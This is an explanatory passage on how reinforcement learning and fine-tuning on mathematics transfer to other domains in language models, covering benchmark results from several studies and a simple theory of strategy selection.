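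A domain such as logic can also be too broad for predicting transfer. *Reasoning Curriculum* (Pang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports results for BoxNet, a logic task that GURU doesn't include. The 32-billion-parameter GURU model scored 0.12% on BoxNet, even though it had practised several kinds of logic puzzle. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 83.85% after mixed training that drew on the task library that BoxNet comes from.

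Pang and colleagues also tested whether training on mathematics can help a model learn other domains later. They trained two models to imitate a few worked solutions, then used RL on mathematics alone, then RL on a mixture of domains. During the mathematics stage, scores rose in science and tables, fell in code and simulation, and stayed near zero in logic. After the mixed stage, however, models that had been through the mathematics stage did better on almost every test, including logic, than models that had skipped it. Qwen3-4B averaged 61.3% with the mathematics stage and 57.7% without it.

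Early training can therefore have an effect that appears only when a model is later trained on the new task, as when GPT-2's training on language helped it learn to classify photographs. But the mathematics stage also added to the total amount of training, so to show that mathematics was responsible, the researchers would need a version with an equally long extra stage in another domain.

The difficulty of the training problems also matters. In another GURU experiment, training on harder mathematics problems instead of a full mixture raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming tasks, from 82.3% to 73.1%.

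### The same training, two different results

In October 2026, Ziheng Cheng's group, which had measured the higher planning score, repeated Huan's experiment with almost the same mathematics problems. One starting model was again Qwen3-14B-Base, and the other was Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The table gives scores on some of the 18 benchmarks before and after RL on mathematics.

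| Benchmark | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
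| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

On 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. Some of these changes are under a point and could be due to chance, but those in planning, common sense and tool use are larger. Gemma learned much less mathematics, so it had less to transfer. The two models also differ in both family and earlier training, so the experiment can't show which of these matters.

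Ziheng Cheng and colleagues' results for Qwen also differ from those of Huan and colleagues, although both groups used the same base model and very similar training. After RL, Huan's group found small gains on IFEval and HaluEval, while Cheng's found losses of about 7 points on each. Even on AIME 2024, which is within the training domain, Huan's RL model scored 55.7% and Cheng's scored 33.1%. Cheng's SFT model scored 63.0% on AIME 2024 and also far outperformed the RL model on GPQA-Diamond. Each group reports one training run per condition, so nobody knows how much the results would change if the same group repeated the training.

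SFT did more damage outside mathematics in this experiment too. Gemma got worse on all 14 non-mathematical benchmarks and Qwen on ten. The example solutions came from a larger Qwen model, and the researchers suggest that its approach was closer to what the smaller Qwen model already did.

### How RL could help one task and harm another

Ziheng Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a simple theory. When a model meets a problem, it first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that worked on the training problems more likely, and this changes the choice on other problems as well. If training continues for long enough, the model uses only the strategies that training supports, in the same proportions as before. The probability of choosing one that works on a new task becomes

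$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{works})=\frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{works and supported})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{supported})}.$$

Suppose a model uses strategies a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training supports only a and b. The probability of c falls to 0. Because a and b had a combined probability of 0.8, a rises to $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and b rises to $0.3/0.8=0.375$.

| The new task needs | Before | After |
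|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| c | 0.2 | 0 |
| b or c | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The model improves on some tasks and fails completely on another, even though it has learned no new strategy. Training problems have more influence on a new task if the model represents them as similar to it, so different strategies can have support on different tasks. A task that shares nothing with the training problems would be unaffected.

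The theory can also explain how the same training raises one model's score and lowers another's. Suppose there is a fourth strategy, d, and a task that either a or c can solve. One model uses a, b, c and d with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and another uses them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Both solve the task half the time. After training that supports a and b, the first model succeeds with probability $0.4/0.5=0.8$ and the second with probability $0.1/0.5=0.2$. Nobody could have predicted this from their equal scores before training, since a score doesn't show which strategies produced the right answers.

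SFT is riskier in this theory because it supports only the strategies in the example solutions. If the teacher always uses a, the student also loses b, even though b works on the training problems, whereas RL would have kept both.

To look for such changes in Qwen's answers, the researchers collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the model before RL and 16 more after it. They had another language model group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three methods, while all 16 answers after RL used the same one.

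About 13% of the answers after RL used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies aren't necessarily new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers with probability $0.95^{16}$, or about 44%.

A version of Qwen trained on both mathematics and code showed a more striking loss. One programming task requires a sum over all pairs in a long list, and a program that sorts the list first can finish in time. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training, the model failed all 1,024 because every program it wrote was too slow. On a different task, it went from no successes to 74. If the theory is right, training suppressed a useful strategy in the first case and strengthened a rare one in the second.

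One loss looks like a new habit of writing more rather than a missing strategy. In a tool-use task, the base model made a single correct request for facts about axolotls. After RL on mathematics, Qwen made the same request but then invented further conversation and repeated the request, so its answer no longer counted as correct.

The theory makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the set of strategies is fixed, that the model can fit all its training problems, and that training changes neither how the model represents problems nor how well it carries out a strategy on the new task. The formula describes the end of very long training, with a very weak penalty for moving away from the original model. In a shorter run, c would become rarer without vanishing. With no penalty, as in Huan and colleagues' training, the theory predicts that only the most likely of the successful strategies survives,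 so b would disappear too.

So far the theory has only explained results after the fact. To test it properly, researchers would have to record a model's strategies before training, predict which outside tasks will improve and which will suffer, and then train the model. Such a test could also help settle what RL does in unfamiliar domains. The GURU researchers think RL probably teaches new skills there, but making a very rare existing strategy more common would produce similar gains.

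The models in these experiments are also small. The two in the October 2026 study have 12 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest in the other studies have 32 billion. A larger model might keep more strategies available or select the right one for a problem more reliably, in which case training in one domain would do less harm in others.

Developers can avoid some of the losses by training on many domains at once. In the GURU experiments, a model trained on a mixture of all six domains did about as well in each as a model trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. But once a model has trained on every domain, its scores no longer show whether training in one improved another.
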